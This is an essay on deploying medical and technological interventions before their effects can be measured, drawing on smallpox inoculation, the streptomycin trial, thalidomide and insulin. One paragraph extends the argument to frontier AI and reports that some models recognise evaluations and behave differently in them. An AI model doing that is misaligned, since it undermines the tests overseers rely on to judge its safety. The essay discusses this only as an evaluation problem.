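# Deploying powerful interventions before their effects can be reliably measured

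## What reliable evaluation is and why some interventions come before it

An intervention is anything people do to a person or a society to change an outcome, such as giving a drug, performing an operation or releasing an AI system. Evaluation means finding out how much good and how much harm an intervention does. Deployment, meaning use outside a controlled test, often comes first. Physicians inoculated people against smallpox, operated on the brains of psychiatric patients and treated a pandemic with both old and new drugs before anyone could say with confidence whether these interventions helped. Only some of them did, but waiting also did harm, because people kept dying of the diseases.

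To know what an intervention did to someone, we must know what would have happened to the same person without it, and nobody can observe both. If a patient takes a pill and recovers, the pill may have worked, or the illness may have been ending anyway. Evaluators usually estimate the missing outcome from a comparison group of people who did not get the intervention. The estimate is reliable only if those people are similar to the ones who did.

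### An invented example

Suppose 400 people catch a fever. Half are strong and half are frail. Without treatment, 5% of the strong and 25% of the frail die. These percentages are the baseline risk, the harm people face without any intervention. A new drug has no effect, but nobody knows this. Doctors have enough for 200 patients and prefer those who look able to tolerate it.

| Who decides | Group | Strong | Frail | Deaths | Death rate |
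|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Drug | 160 | 40 | 18 | 9% |
| Doctors | No drug | 40 | 160 | 42 | 21% |
| Chance | Drug | 100 | 100 | 30 | 15% |
| Chance | No drug | 100 | 100 | 30 | 15% |

The rate ratio is how often an outcome occurs with the intervention divided by how often it occurs without it. When doctors choose who gets the drug, the ratio is 9/21, or 0.43, so a drug with no effect appears to prevent more than half of all deaths. This is selection bias, a false difference that arises because the treated people already differed from the untreated. If the doctors had instead favored frail patients in the same proportions, the ratio would have been 2.3 and the drug would have looked harmful.

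Comparing strong patients only with other strong patients corrects for strength, but this method works only for differences that somebody has recorded. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug. The last two rows of the table show the average result; real coin tosses might put 104 strong patients on one side and 96 on the other. Any remaining imbalance is due to luck alone, even in traits nobody has thought of, and statisticians can calculate how much imbalance to expect. If the drug prevented a third of deaths, a typical trial of this size would show 20 deaths against 30. If the drug did nothing, luck would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight, so a careful reader would ask for a larger trial.

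Blinding means hiding who received what from the patients, the people who judge the results, or both. It reduces bias from expectation, since hope can influence a patient's report and a doctor's reading of a scan. Harry Gold and colleagues at Cornell University refined the technique in the 1930s. *A Brief History of the Randomized Controlled Trial* (Meldrum, 2000) reports that one of them traced the idea to blindfold tests in cigarette advertisements.

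Even a randomised and blinded trial can mislead if the investigators measure the wrong outcome. A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Suppose a drug lowers patients' temperature overnight but doesn't change the number of deaths. The drug would look successful in a trial that recorded only temperature. Surrogates are attractive because they give results sooner. Meldrum describes how the AIDS campaigners of ACT UP asked researchers to count CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, instead of waiting for deaths.

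### How medicine acquired these methods

Some physicians saw the need for fair comparison long before they had statistics to analyze the results. In 1816 Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, an army surgeon, described how 366 sick soldiers had been assigned in rotation to three surgeons, only one of whom let blood. That surgeon lost 35 men, and the other two lost six between them. Historians doubt some of the report, but if it is accurate, the patients of the surgeon who let blood died at about 12 times the rate of the others. The James Lind Library's *The advent of fair treatment allocation schedules in clinical trials* retells the case and counts 240 reports before 1948 that used alternation or some other potentially unbiased way of forming groups, 26 of them from before 1900. In an 1854 account of testing whether belladonna prevented scarlet fever, Thomas Graham Balfour explained taking 151 boys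 alternately from a list "to avoid the imputation of selection". Iain Chalmers quotes this explanation in the James Lind Library's *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*.

Alternation lets anyone who knows which group the last patient joined predict where the next one will go. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that a doctor with that knowledge may describe the trial differently to a promising patient, or not approach a weak one at all. This kind of bias occurred in a British trial of serum for pneumonia in the early 1930s, where investigators steered older patients into the control group so as not to waste serum on them. The Medical Research Council (MRC), the public body behind the trial, asked the statistician Austin Bradford Hill to review it, and the MRC's secretary then suppressed the review. According to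 Matthews (2026), Hill knew all this and still defended alternation in a famous textbook, which dropped the advice only in 1955.

The trial that made random allocation famous tested streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. Post-war Britain had few dollars and could buy only a little of the drug. John Crofton, who ran the trial's branch at the Brompton Hospital in London, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that Hill argued it would be unethical not to compare streptomycin with bed rest, the standard treatment, because the drug was so scarce and patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered unaided. Hill used random numbers to draw up the order of treatment for the trial's 107 patients, and the organisers kept each assignment in a sealed envelope until they had accepted the patient. Three specialists graded the chest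 X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died. Crofton gives 15 deaths among the 52 on bed rest alone, but the calculations in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) fit 14. With 14 deaths, the ratio of the death rates is 0.27, and chance alone would produce so large a gap in fewer than one in a hundred trials. X-rays showed improvement in 51% of the streptomycin group and 8% of the bed-rest group, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017). The advantage faded over the next six months as the bacteria became resistant to the drug, with 8 more deaths in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the other. On Crofton's figures the ratio for the whole year was 0.47, so anyone who had stopped counting at six months would have considerably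 overestimated streptomycin's benefit.

Historians disagree about what randomisation contributed. Chalmers, a James Lind Library author, holds that Hill wanted random numbers because doctors could not guess them, and that statistical theory had little to do with it. Matthews accepts this account of Hill's motive but thinks it undersells the method, because concealing treatment assignments stops tampering, while only randomisation deals with differences between patients that nobody suspects. A trial can have either protection without the other, and both matter.

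The thalidomide disaster made controlled evidence a legal requirement. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Distributors sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that more than 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it had severe malformations, many with shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 two physicians, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently identified the cause. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that McBride had seen malformations in up to 20% of babies exposed to the drug, compared with the usual 1.5%.

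Under the American law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were insufficient and largely anecdotal. Her refusal prevented sales, but the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American physicians, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 births of malformed children in the United States to it. Congress responded in October 1962 with *Public Law 87-781*, which required manufacturers to show before sale that a drug was effective as well as safe, with proof from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The new requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and had failed on safety. The FDA did not settle the rules calling for a control group,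 the exclusion of bias and a statistical analysis until 1970, after manufacturers had gone to court, as Meldrum recounts.

### Why the evidence may be missing

Interventions run ahead of evaluation in three situations, which call for different remedies.

Some interventions come before reliable evaluation because no method for evaluating them exists. A physician of 1750 who bled patients with pneumonia saw them one at a time, remembered the recoveries, and had no accepted procedure for separating the effect of bleeding from the course of the disease. More diligence of the same kind would not have helped. Practitioners each came to trust their own set of remedies, and this habit continued even after better methods existed. When the physician Richard Doll surveyed the recommended treatments for peptic ulcer in 1948, the list often ran through every letter of the alphabet. The nearest modern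 equivalent is an effect on a whole society, because there is no unaffected society to compare it with.

In other cases investigators have a method but no time to use it. Researchers in the Second World War knew how to run a controlled comparison, but penicillin was scarce, soldiers were dying of infections and the drug's action was dramatic. They gave it and compared the results with past cases, which was good enough for penicillin. In 1946 the US Veterans Administration also went without an untreated group when it tested streptomycin, in order to recruit enough patients. Meldrum judges that its trials failed to produce evidence that held beyond their own patients. Lung tuberculosis often improves by itself, so past cases are a poor guide to how patients would have done without the drug. Time is also short when an effect takes years to appear and the decision is due this month.

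The remaining possibility, a method that measures the wrong thing, is more dangerous because its results can falsely reassure people. Mice, the usual test animals of the 1950s, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, though exactly what testing Grünenthal carried out is still in dispute. Better trials of the kind then in use might not have helped either. The drug damages an embryo between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so a faultless randomised trial of thalidomide as a sleeping pill, in adults who were not pregnant, would probably have led to a recommendation. Tolbutamide, a pill that lowers blood sugar in diabetics, had a similar history. In 1969 it was dropped early from a large American trial because more patients taking it were dying of vascular disease. Many physicians rejected the finding and kept prescribing the drug, arguing among other things that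 the groups had differed in severity of disease.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

Anyone who must decide on weak evidence may adopt an intervention that does harm or withhold one that would help. *Orphans in the Market* describes how the FDA, after 1962, weighed approving unsafe drugs against delaying life-saving ones, and chose to concentrate on evaluating drugs before sale.

Drug laws have mostly been a response to the first mistake. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a toxic solvent killed 105 Americans, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts, and Congress passed a safety law the next year. Thalidomide led to the law of 1962. A drug that arrives three years late causes no such scandal, because the deaths it would have prevented are attributed to the disease. The streptomycin figures show how many such deaths there can be. Within six months,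 27% of the patients on bed rest had died, compared with 7% of those on the drug, so about 20 of every hundred patients without it died who would otherwise have lived at least that long. No doctor on the ward could have identified those 20, and only comparing the two groups showed that there were any.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, calls the American laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames them for the inefficiency of drug development today. The laws were responses to crises, but determining whether they caused more deaths than they prevented would require an estimate of how many patients died because drugs were delayed, and nobody records that number.

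The harm from wrongly adopting a treatment can be just as hard to notice. Physicians noticed thalidomide's harm because babies are so rarely born with missing limbs. The extra deaths on tolbutamide were vascular deaths among diabetics, which physicians expected to see anyway. Detecting a harm that adds to a common cause of death requires a comparison group, just as detecting a missed benefit does. An ethical condition for setting one up is equipoise, which means that informed experts disagree about which of two treatments is better.

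### The Collingridge dilemma

For many technologies, evidence of their effects comes only from use, so people cannot wait for it before deploying them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects appear only as people build a technology into products, spread it and arrange their lives around it. Those same steps make the technology harder to change.

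The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a blunter version, that social consequences "cannot be predicted" early in a technology's life. That goes too far, at least if applied to drugs, since Kelsey worried about thalidomide in pregnancy while its sellers were still calling it safe. Drugs are also among the easier things to recall. Britain withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, most other countries followed by 1962, and the wave of malformations ended. But tolbutamide, which had become part of physicians' routine care of diabetics, was much harder to remove from use.

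AI systems belong among these cases because they present most of the difficulties at once. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, developers mainly measure its performance on set tasks, which is a surrogate for its effects on users. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. By the time a two-year study of users is finished, the developer may have replaced the model, and for effects on schooling or politics there may be no unaffected population left to compare. Meanwhile, firms and public offices reorganise their work around the systems, which makes it harder to change course later. Withholding AI systems can also do harm. Someone who can't reach a doctor might get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and if a regulator or developer prevents this, nobody will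 record the harm to that person.

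## Smallpox inoculation

Smallpox accounted for about 7% of burials in London in the decades around 1700, and it scarred or blinded many survivors. Survivors almost never caught it again. In inoculation, an operator infected a healthy person with matter from a smallpox patient's sores, hoping to cause a mild case that would protect the person for life. People in China, India and the Ottoman Empire practiced inoculation before Western Europeans did. Historians also call it variolation, to distinguish it from the later method of vaccination.

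Jurin described the operation in *An Account of the Success of Inoculating the Small Pox* (1724). The operator soaked a scrap of lint in pus, carried it warm to the patient's house, laid it on a shallow cut in the arm or leg and left it under a plaster for a day. Fever usually began on the eighth day and the rash on the ninth. The patient then had real smallpox and could die of it or infect someone else.

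Inoculation reached London and Boston in 1721. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who had seen it in Constantinople as the British ambassador's wife, asked the surgeon Charles Maitland to inoculate her daughter in London that April. In August Maitland inoculated six condemned prisoners, who had agreed in return for a pardon. All six lived, and one of the women then nursed a smallpox patient for six weeks without falling ill. The six survivals were weak evidence of safety, because even if inoculation killed one person in 50, a group of six would all survive nearly nine times out of ten. In Boston, during a severe epidemic, the minister Cotton Mather promoted the method after hearing of it from an enslaved African man in his household. The physician Zabdiel Boylston tried it first on his own child and an enslaved servant.

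### Counting only deaths

Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, Yorkshire, began inoculating in December 1721 and met fierce local opposition. In response, Nettleton asked around the district how many people had caught smallpox naturally and how many had died. By the end of 1722, he had counted 636 deaths among 3,405 natural cases, or 19%, and no deaths among about 60 inoculated patients. At the death rate for natural smallpox, about 11 of them would have died. *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments* (Boylston, 2010) describes this comparison as the earliest known use of numbers to assess a medical intervention. Nettleton expected some inoculated patients to die eventually, and proposed to judge those deaths by "Merchant's Logick", weighing losses against profits.

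James Jurin, a physician and mathematician, was secretary of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body. He had been working from London's bills of mortality, which listed burials by cause and so gave the number of smallpox deaths but not the number of cases. Nettleton's inquiries supplied the number of cases. Jurin advertised for more reports and asked inoculators for every case, with names, ages and outcomes. The James Lind Library's *James Jurin* explains that asking for every case kept correspondents from sending only their successes.

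Inoculation could also cause boils and other lesser injuries, but Jurin left these out. Natural smallpox caused them too, and nobody could collect a complete record of those it caused, so counting the ones from inoculation would have made the comparison unfair. Counting only deaths also avoided arguments about how severe a case had been. People could still dispute the cause of a death, and Jurin counted every death that anyone had blamed on inoculation. These included the death of Francis Bacon, a 17-year-old who showed no reaction to two inoculations and died of a fever three months after the second.

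Under this rule, the count by the end of 1723 was 9 deaths among 440 people who had developed smallpox from inoculation, or one in 49. Jurin printed the details of all nine deaths and a table showing the risk for readers who rejected some of them. Excluding three deaths reduced the risk to one in 73, and excluding eight reduced it to one in 440.

In 1726 Jurin and Zabdiel Boylston published larger totals, Jurin's from England and Boylston's from Boston. The last column of this table shows the death rate in natural smallpox divided by the death rate after inoculation.

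| Place | Natural smallpox | Death rate | Inoculated | Death rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 844 of 5,759 died | 14.7% | 6 of 282 died | 2.1% | 6.9 |
| England, as printed | 2,848 of 22,151 died | 12.9% | 13 of 624 died | 2.1% | 6.2 |
| England, corrected | 2,848 of 17,151 died | 16.6% | 13 of 624 died | 2.1% | 8.0 |

The James Lind Library's commentary on Boston prints the first two rows of counts but gives the English ratio as 8.0, which does not follow from them. Edward Huth's commentary in the same library gives Jurin's total as 17,151 natural cases, which does produce 8.0. The number of survivors was most likely misprinted as 19,303 instead of 14,303. The ratio of the death rate after inoculation to the death rate from natural smallpox is 0.15 for Boston and 0.13 for England.

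### Whether the groups were alike

Critics quickly noticed that the people who were inoculated differed from those who caught smallpox naturally. William Wagstaffe, a London physician, objected that nearly all the inoculated were children, and claimed that natural smallpox killed only 1% of children. Isaac Massey, an apothecary, pointed out that inoculators chose healthy people and nursed them well, while many who died of natural smallpox were poor or already ill. Massey suggested that with equal care, natural smallpox would kill no more than one patient in 40, or 2.5%, which is hardly worse than inoculation.

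Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, fitted a curve to smallpox death rates by age in Verona. The rate is very high in infancy, falls to about 5% near age 11 and rises again in adults. The curve predicts about 50 deaths among patients of the same ages as Jurin's 440, but Jurin counted at most nine. This rough check suggests that age explains little of the difference, unless smallpox was far milder in England than in Verona.

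Health is harder to check, because Jurin's tables of natural cases did not record who had been ill beforehand or how anyone was nursed. The best evidence comes from comparing England with Boston. In *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotesworth*, Jurin conceded that English operators chose their patients more cautiously than operators in Boston, who had inoculated weak patients and pregnant women as well as the strong. Yet the death rate after inoculation was 2.1% in both places. If careful selection had produced most of England's low death rate, Boston's rate should have been clearly higher. But Boston's six deaths are too few to settle this, because the true rate there could easily have been twice as high.

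Some errors made inoculation look worse than it was. During epidemics, operators sometimes inoculated people who had already caught smallpox. One Boston housekeeper broke out in a rash on the third day, far too early for the inoculation to have caused it, but her death still counted against the method.

An average death rate could also hide differences between groups. Huth reproduces figures that Benjamin Franklin collected from a later Boston epidemic, in 1753 or 1754. Among white Bostonians, 8.9% of people who caught smallpox naturally died, compared with 1.2% of those inoculated. Among Black Bostonians, the figures were 12.8% and 5.0%, although the 5.0% rests on only seven deaths among 139 people. The ratio of the inoculated death rate to the natural one was 0.13 for white Bostonians and 0.39 for Black Bostonians.

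Critics also objected that, however patients were chosen, everyone inoculated ran the risk of dying from it, while someone who refused might never catch smallpox. Jurin answered by calculating the risk for the whole population rather than only for those who caught the disease. Of every 1,000 people buried in London, 72 had died of smallpox and 386 of conditions that killed infants. Excluding those infant deaths, smallpox killed 72 of the remaining 614, or 11.7%. This figure includes people who never caught smallpox and is 5.6 times the 2.1% who died after inoculation, so inoculation's advantage was smaller by this measure but still large.

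Jurin had a weaker answer to the charge that inoculation spread smallpox. Deaths from the disease in London rose from 2,167 in 1722 to 3,271 in 1723, and some people blamed the new practice. Jurin replied that operators had inoculated only 68 Londoners in 1723, when about 20,000 others must have caught smallpox naturally. This was a reasonable defence for a city where smallpox was always present. In a town without smallpox, however, one inoculated person could start an epidemic, and the resulting deaths would be counted as natural smallpox. To detect this harm, investigators would have to compare towns that allowed inoculation with similar towns that did not, because comparing inoculated people with their neighbours would miss it.

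### Bernoulli's break-even risk

French physicians were slower to accept inoculation. In 1760 the Academy of Sciences in Paris heard a paper in favor of it by Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician trained in medicine. Bernoulli calculated how much longer people would live on average if everyone were made immune at birth.

The model assumes that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it and kills one in eight of those it infects. Bernoulli took the number of people alive at each age from a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled from records in Breslau, now Wrocław. *Table I of Daniel Bernoulli* gives the results for a group of 1,300 newborns. During the first year, 137 of them catch smallpox and 17 die of it, while 283 die of other causes. Of the 1,000 who reach their first birthday, 896 have not had smallpox. In the second year, 99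 of these catch it and 12 die. By age 16, smallpox has killed 91 of the original group, and only 94 of the 622 survivors have never had it.

Bernoulli then removed smallpox deaths from the table. On these assumptions, the number alive at age *x* rises by a factor of 8/(7 + e^(−*x*/8)), which gives 697 survivors at 16 instead of 622. The gain is 75 people rather than the 91 who had died of smallpox, because other diseases would have killed some of those 91. Summing the years lived at every age gives a rise in life expectancy at birth from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

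So far this assumes that inoculation is harmless. Suppose instead that it kills a proportion *r* of newborns at once, and the rest can expect 29.75 years. The average is then (1 − *r*) × 29.75. Inoculation breaks even when this equals the 26.58 years people could expect without it:

*r* = 1 − 26.58/29.75 = 0.107, or about 11%.

Inoculation lengthens the average life if its risk of death is below the break-even level. It adds 3.0 years at a risk of one death in 200, a common estimate in 1760, and 2.5 years at the 2.1% risk of the 1720s. Others have since applied this form of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

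The break-even risk depends heavily on how deadly natural smallpox is. Let *c* be the proportion of natural cases that die, and *s* the proportion of living people who have not had smallpox, which is 19% in Halley's table. The break-even risk is then *c*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *cs*), which follows from a formula that Dietz and Heesterbeek derive. This gives 10.4% with Bernoulli's *c* of one in eight, close to the result above, and 2.0% with Massey's one in 40. Inoculation in the 1720s killed 2.1% of those inoculated, so if Massey was right, a family that could afford good nursing gained nothing from it. Jurin's data could not exclude this. By 1760 the uncertainty mattered much less, because a London inoculation hospital was reporting only one death in 593, a risk at which inoculation was worthwhile even on Massey's figure.

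Bernoulli's model also assumes inoculation at birth, but operators had little experience with newborns and usually waited until a child was about five. In Jurin's table of 1724, 25 children under two developed smallpox from inoculation and two of them died. That is 8%, which is near the break-even point, though two deaths are weak evidence. In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760), Bernoulli proposed a way to get better evidence by inoculating the children in an orphans' hospital and publishing the results every year.

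### D'Alembert's lottery

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the paper before the same academy in November 1760. He supported inoculation but thought Bernoulli's calculation could not justify it. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) reproduces his main example, in which a man of 30 can expect to live another 30 years, or 34 if he is inoculated, but inoculation has a one in 200 chance of killing him within a month. D'Alembert argued that the man might reasonably refuse, because he would be risking his best years now for four more after the age of 60, when he would be less able to enjoy them.

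In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), D'Alembert illustrated the point with an imaginary lottery. Half of those who enter die immediately, and the others live 100 years. An entrant's life expectancy is 50 years, more than most people have left, but hardly anyone would enter. He concluded that an immediate risk matters more than the same risk spread over a lifetime, and that everyone who calculated with average lifespans had ignored this.

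The lottery shows that a longer average life is not always the better choice, but it is a poor comparison for inoculation, partly because the scale is different. With inoculation, a one in 200 chance of losing 30 years is an average loss of 0.15 years, or about eight weeks, against a gain of four years. To refuse only because the loss would come sooner, the man would have to value one year lost now above 26 years gained later. D'Alembert admitted that he had no rule for weighing earlier years against later ones.

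The other difference is who gains and when. As Gosztonyi notes, d'Alembert seems to forget that the extra years are an average. In Bernoulli's model, smallpox kills one person in thirteen, and preventing it gives each of those people about 41 more years and everyone else nothing. More than half of the smallpox deaths come before the age of five, so for a child the danger of refusing was almost as immediate as the danger of inoculation. Someone who has not had smallpox has a one in 64 chance of dying from it each year. If inoculation kills one in 200, then after about four months a group that accepts it has more members alive than a group that refuses, and it stays ahead at every later age. With the 2.1% risk of the 1720s, this takes about 18 months, while an adult entering the lottery would wait decades for the same result.

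D'Alembert's argument is stronger for adults, because Bernoulli assumed that people of all ages catch smallpox equally often. Bernoulli knew this was unrealistic but had no data by age. Dietz and Heesterbeek's analysis of deaths in The Hague suggests that the chance of infection peaked at around age seven. A man who had reached 30 without catching smallpox probably faced a yearly risk lower than one in 64, so the benefit of inoculation would have taken longer to outweigh its risk.

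Bernoulli had in effect answered the lottery argument before d'Alembert made it. In the *Réflexions*, he imagined dividing all fatal diseases into 14 classes, each preventable by an inoculation that kills one person in 100. A child who underwent all 14 would survive with probability 0.99 to the 14th power, or 87%. The 13% who died at once would be about half the share that ordinary diseases already killed in the first year of life. When the baseline risk is that high and that early, even a considerable immediate risk can be worth taking.

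Once the dispute had begun, Bernoulli mostly replied with contempt. In a 1768 letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, he complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had decided to read nothing more by him. Tröhler reports in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* that Bernoulli saw no difference between what the calculation recommended and what individual citizens would rationally choose.

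D'Alembert was right on this point. Bernoulli wrote partly from the standpoint of the state, valuing each additional subject at about 20 livres a year in royal revenue and describing a child who died before 16 as pure expense. A state can average its gains and losses over a population, but a father who has his son inoculated may lose his only child, and d'Alembert thought the father would reproach himself forever. The father could use Bernoulli's model to see which choice gave his son the better chance of living, but not to decide how much weight to give to having caused the death himself.

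### Watson's experiments and vaccination

Meanwhile inoculation became safer. From the 1760s, a lighter, cheaper form of the operation made inoculation familiar across Britain (Bennett 2020, *Fire with Fire*). By 1765 fewer than one patient in 500 died, a tenth of the rate in Jurin's day. Many physicians credited the treatments they gave beforehand, which included purges, a meatless diet and mercury.

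In 1767 William Watson, physician to the Foundling Hospital, a London home for abandoned children, tested some of these treatments on 74 children. According to the James Lind Library's account, Watson gave all the children the same food, clothing and dormitories and inoculated each group at the same time with the same matter. Some children received mercury, some a mild laxative and some no medicine. The hospital's governors required inoculation for every child who was not immune, so Watson could compare ways of inoculating but had no uninoculated group to test whether inoculation itself was beneficial.

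At a death rate of one in 500, probably none of the 74 children would die, so Watson needed a surrogate outcome. He had attendants count the pocks on each child, since physicians knew that patients with more pocks were more likely to die. In the first experiment, the untreated children averaged 26 pocks, against 7 for those given mercury with a strong laxative and 6 for those given the mild laxative. But one untreated boy had 200 pocks, and without him his group's average falls to about 9. The untreated group was also all boys, while the other two were half girls. In the second experiment, children given mercury averaged more pocks than untreated children, 72 against 18, largely because one child given mercury had 440.

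Watson concluded that mercury added nothing to a mild laxative. A modern analysis of the same counts finds no statistically significant difference between any treatment and no treatment. The groups were too small to prove the medicines useless, but the experiments gave physicians no good reason to credit the medicines with the fall in deaths.

In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner inoculated a child with cowpox, a mild infection that milkmaids often caught, and found that the child then resisted smallpox. Vaccination, as this became known, gave similar protection to inoculation with smallpox at a tiny fraction of the risk, and it spread around the world after Jenner published his findings in 1798. It succeeded even in France, where, according to ThatsMaths' *The End of Smallpox* (2012), inoculation had never become common despite Bernoulli's analysis. Because cowpox cannot turn into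 smallpox, vaccinated people also could not start smallpox epidemics, a risk of inoculation that could not be measured from Jurin's tables.

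## Insulin and the effects that need no trial

In Jurin's figures, natural smallpox was six to eight times as deadly as inoculation, but critics could still argue that the two groups of patients were not alike. In 1922 physicians in Toronto gave insulin to people dying of diabetes, who improved so much and so quickly that the physicians adopted the treatment without a comparison group. Later work on when trials are unnecessary helps to explain why they were right.

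### Starvation as a treatment

Insulin is a hormone that lets the body use sugar. In type 1 diabetes, the form that usually affects children, the pancreas stops making it. Sugar then builds up in the blood and spills into the urine, while the body burns fat instead and releases acidic substances called ketones. Without treatment the patient wastes away, falls into a coma and dies.

From 1915, two leading American specialists, Frederick Allen and Elliott Joslin, treated diabetes by near-starvation. They made patients fast until the sugar disappeared from their urine, then allowed only as much food as kept it from returning. Elizabeth Hughes weighed 75 pounds when she fell ill at 11, and 45 pounds by the winter of 1921. Mazur (2011), in *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?*, reviewed Allen's published cases. Of the eight patients who were under ten when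 Allen first admitted them, six had died by February 1918, and the other two had started treatment only about a year before. Allen acknowledged that four patients in the whole series had died of starvation.

Joslin considered his own impression of the fasting diet "of far more value than any statistics". His statistics were poor. In one table he compared 408 fatal cases from before the diet or during its first year with a group of 500 that included the same 408. The share who had died within a year of falling ill was 16.9% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, and Joslin called such tables "irrefutable evidence" of progress. Mazur accepts that fasting probably postponed some comas but finds little sign that it lengthened children's lives beyond that.

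Allen and Joslin were also among the first American physicians to use insulin. They had been as confident in the diet as they later were in insulin, so no one could have told from their confidence which treatment worked.

### The first injections

Several researchers had already tried extracts of animal pancreas. In Berlin, Georg Zuelzer injected five diabetic patients and reported the results in 1908, but impurities in the extract caused fever. In Toronto in 1921, the surgeon Frederick Banting and the student Charles Best made an extract that lowered blood sugar in diabetic dogs. Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who weighed 65 pounds and was living on 450 calories a day, received the first injection of this extract on 11 January 1922. It did so little good that his doctors stopped. The biochemist James Collip then used alcohol to remove most of the impurities, and Thompson began daily injections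 of the purer extract on 23 January. University of Toronto Libraries' *From Embarrassment to Triumph* gives the measurements.

| | Extract of 11 January | Extract of 23 January |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | fell from 0.44% to 0.32% | fell from 0.52% to 0.12%, which is normal |
| Sugar in urine | fell from 91.5 to 84 grams a day | almost disappeared |
| Ketones in urine | still strongly positive | disappeared |
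| Condition | no better, with an abscess | brighter and stronger |

The failed first injection showed that hope and attention could not explain the result of the second. The same hopeful doctors had given it to the same boy in the same hospital 12 days earlier, and he had barely changed.

Fasting also lowered sugar, so lower sugar alone would have been weak evidence that insulin worked. But patients on insulin could eat. According to University of Toronto Libraries' *The Discovery and Early Development of Insulin*, Elizabeth Hughes gained ten pounds in her first five weeks of treatment, on 2,500 calories a day. Teddy Ryder, who weighed 27 pounds at age five, lived to 76.

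The Toronto group published its results for Thompson and six other patients in March 1922. By early 1923, more than 250 physicians in the United States and Canada were treating over 1,000 patients. The drug company Eli Lilly had learned to make insulin in large quantities, and insulin was available throughout the world within two years, according to the James Lind Library's *The introduction of successful treatment of diabetes mellitus with insulin*. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical history, nobody ran a randomised trial to justify its use, and withholding it would have seemed unethical.

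For much of 1922 there was only enough insulin for a few critically ill patients. Hill later used the scarcity of streptomycin to justify a randomised trial, and the Toronto physicians could have made the same argument. But they already knew that severe diabetes in childhood was fatal, so they would have learned nothing new from an untreated control group.

### A rule for dramatic effects

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues proposed a rule for recognising such cases. It compares how fast patients change under treatment with how fast they changed before it. If the first rate is more than about 10 times the second, and the probability of getting the result by chance is below 0.01, the treatment very likely works and doctors can trust the result without a trial.

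One of their examples is a port-wine stain, a red birthmark that does not fade by itself. Suppose a stain has stayed the same for 10 years, or 120 months, and improves within three months of a laser treatment. The rate under treatment is one improvement in three months. The rate before treatment was zero, but dividing by zero is impossible, so Glasziou and colleagues count half an improvement in the 120 months:

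rate ratio = (1/3)/(0.5/120) = 80.

This is far above 10, but one patient does not meet the condition about chance. The 10 years before treatment contain 40 three-month periods, and the period after treatment is the 41st. If the stain was going to improve in one of them anyway, the probability that it would be the last is 1/41, or 0.024. With two patients who had the same history, the probability would be 0.0006. Glasziou and colleagues call the single case "relatively convincing" and suggest photographing the stain every three months, then asking people who do not know the treatment date to choose the best picture.

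The calculation for Leonard Thompson is similar. He had been getting worse since he entered hospital 52 days before the second extract, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *First Clinical Trials*, and he improved within a day of receiving it. The ratio is (1/1)/(0.5/52), or 104, and the probability of this timing by chance is 1 in 53. That is too high to rule out chance from one patient alone, but all seven patients in the March paper improved.

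The threshold of 10 is meant to exclude selection bias. In the invented example, the fever killed frail patients five times as often as strong ones. If doctors had given the useless drug to every strong patient and no frail ones, the ratio would have been 5, and no other choice of patients could have made it larger. For selection to produce a false ratio of 10, some trait would have to multiply the risk of death at least tenfold, and doctors would have to sort patients by it very closely. Glasziou and colleagues cite simulations that likewise showed that only implausibly strong bias could explain ratios beyond 5 to 10. They describe the threshold as a rule of thumb and ask for more research on it.

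Smallpox inoculation falls short of this threshold. So does streptomycin for tuberculosis of the lungs, with a ratio of about 3.7 at six months. Yet Glasziou and colleagues list streptomycin for tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, as a dramatic effect. Lung tuberculosis often improved without treatment, but tuberculous meningitis almost always killed, so even a modest number of survivors was strong evidence.

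### Death rates at Joslin's clinic

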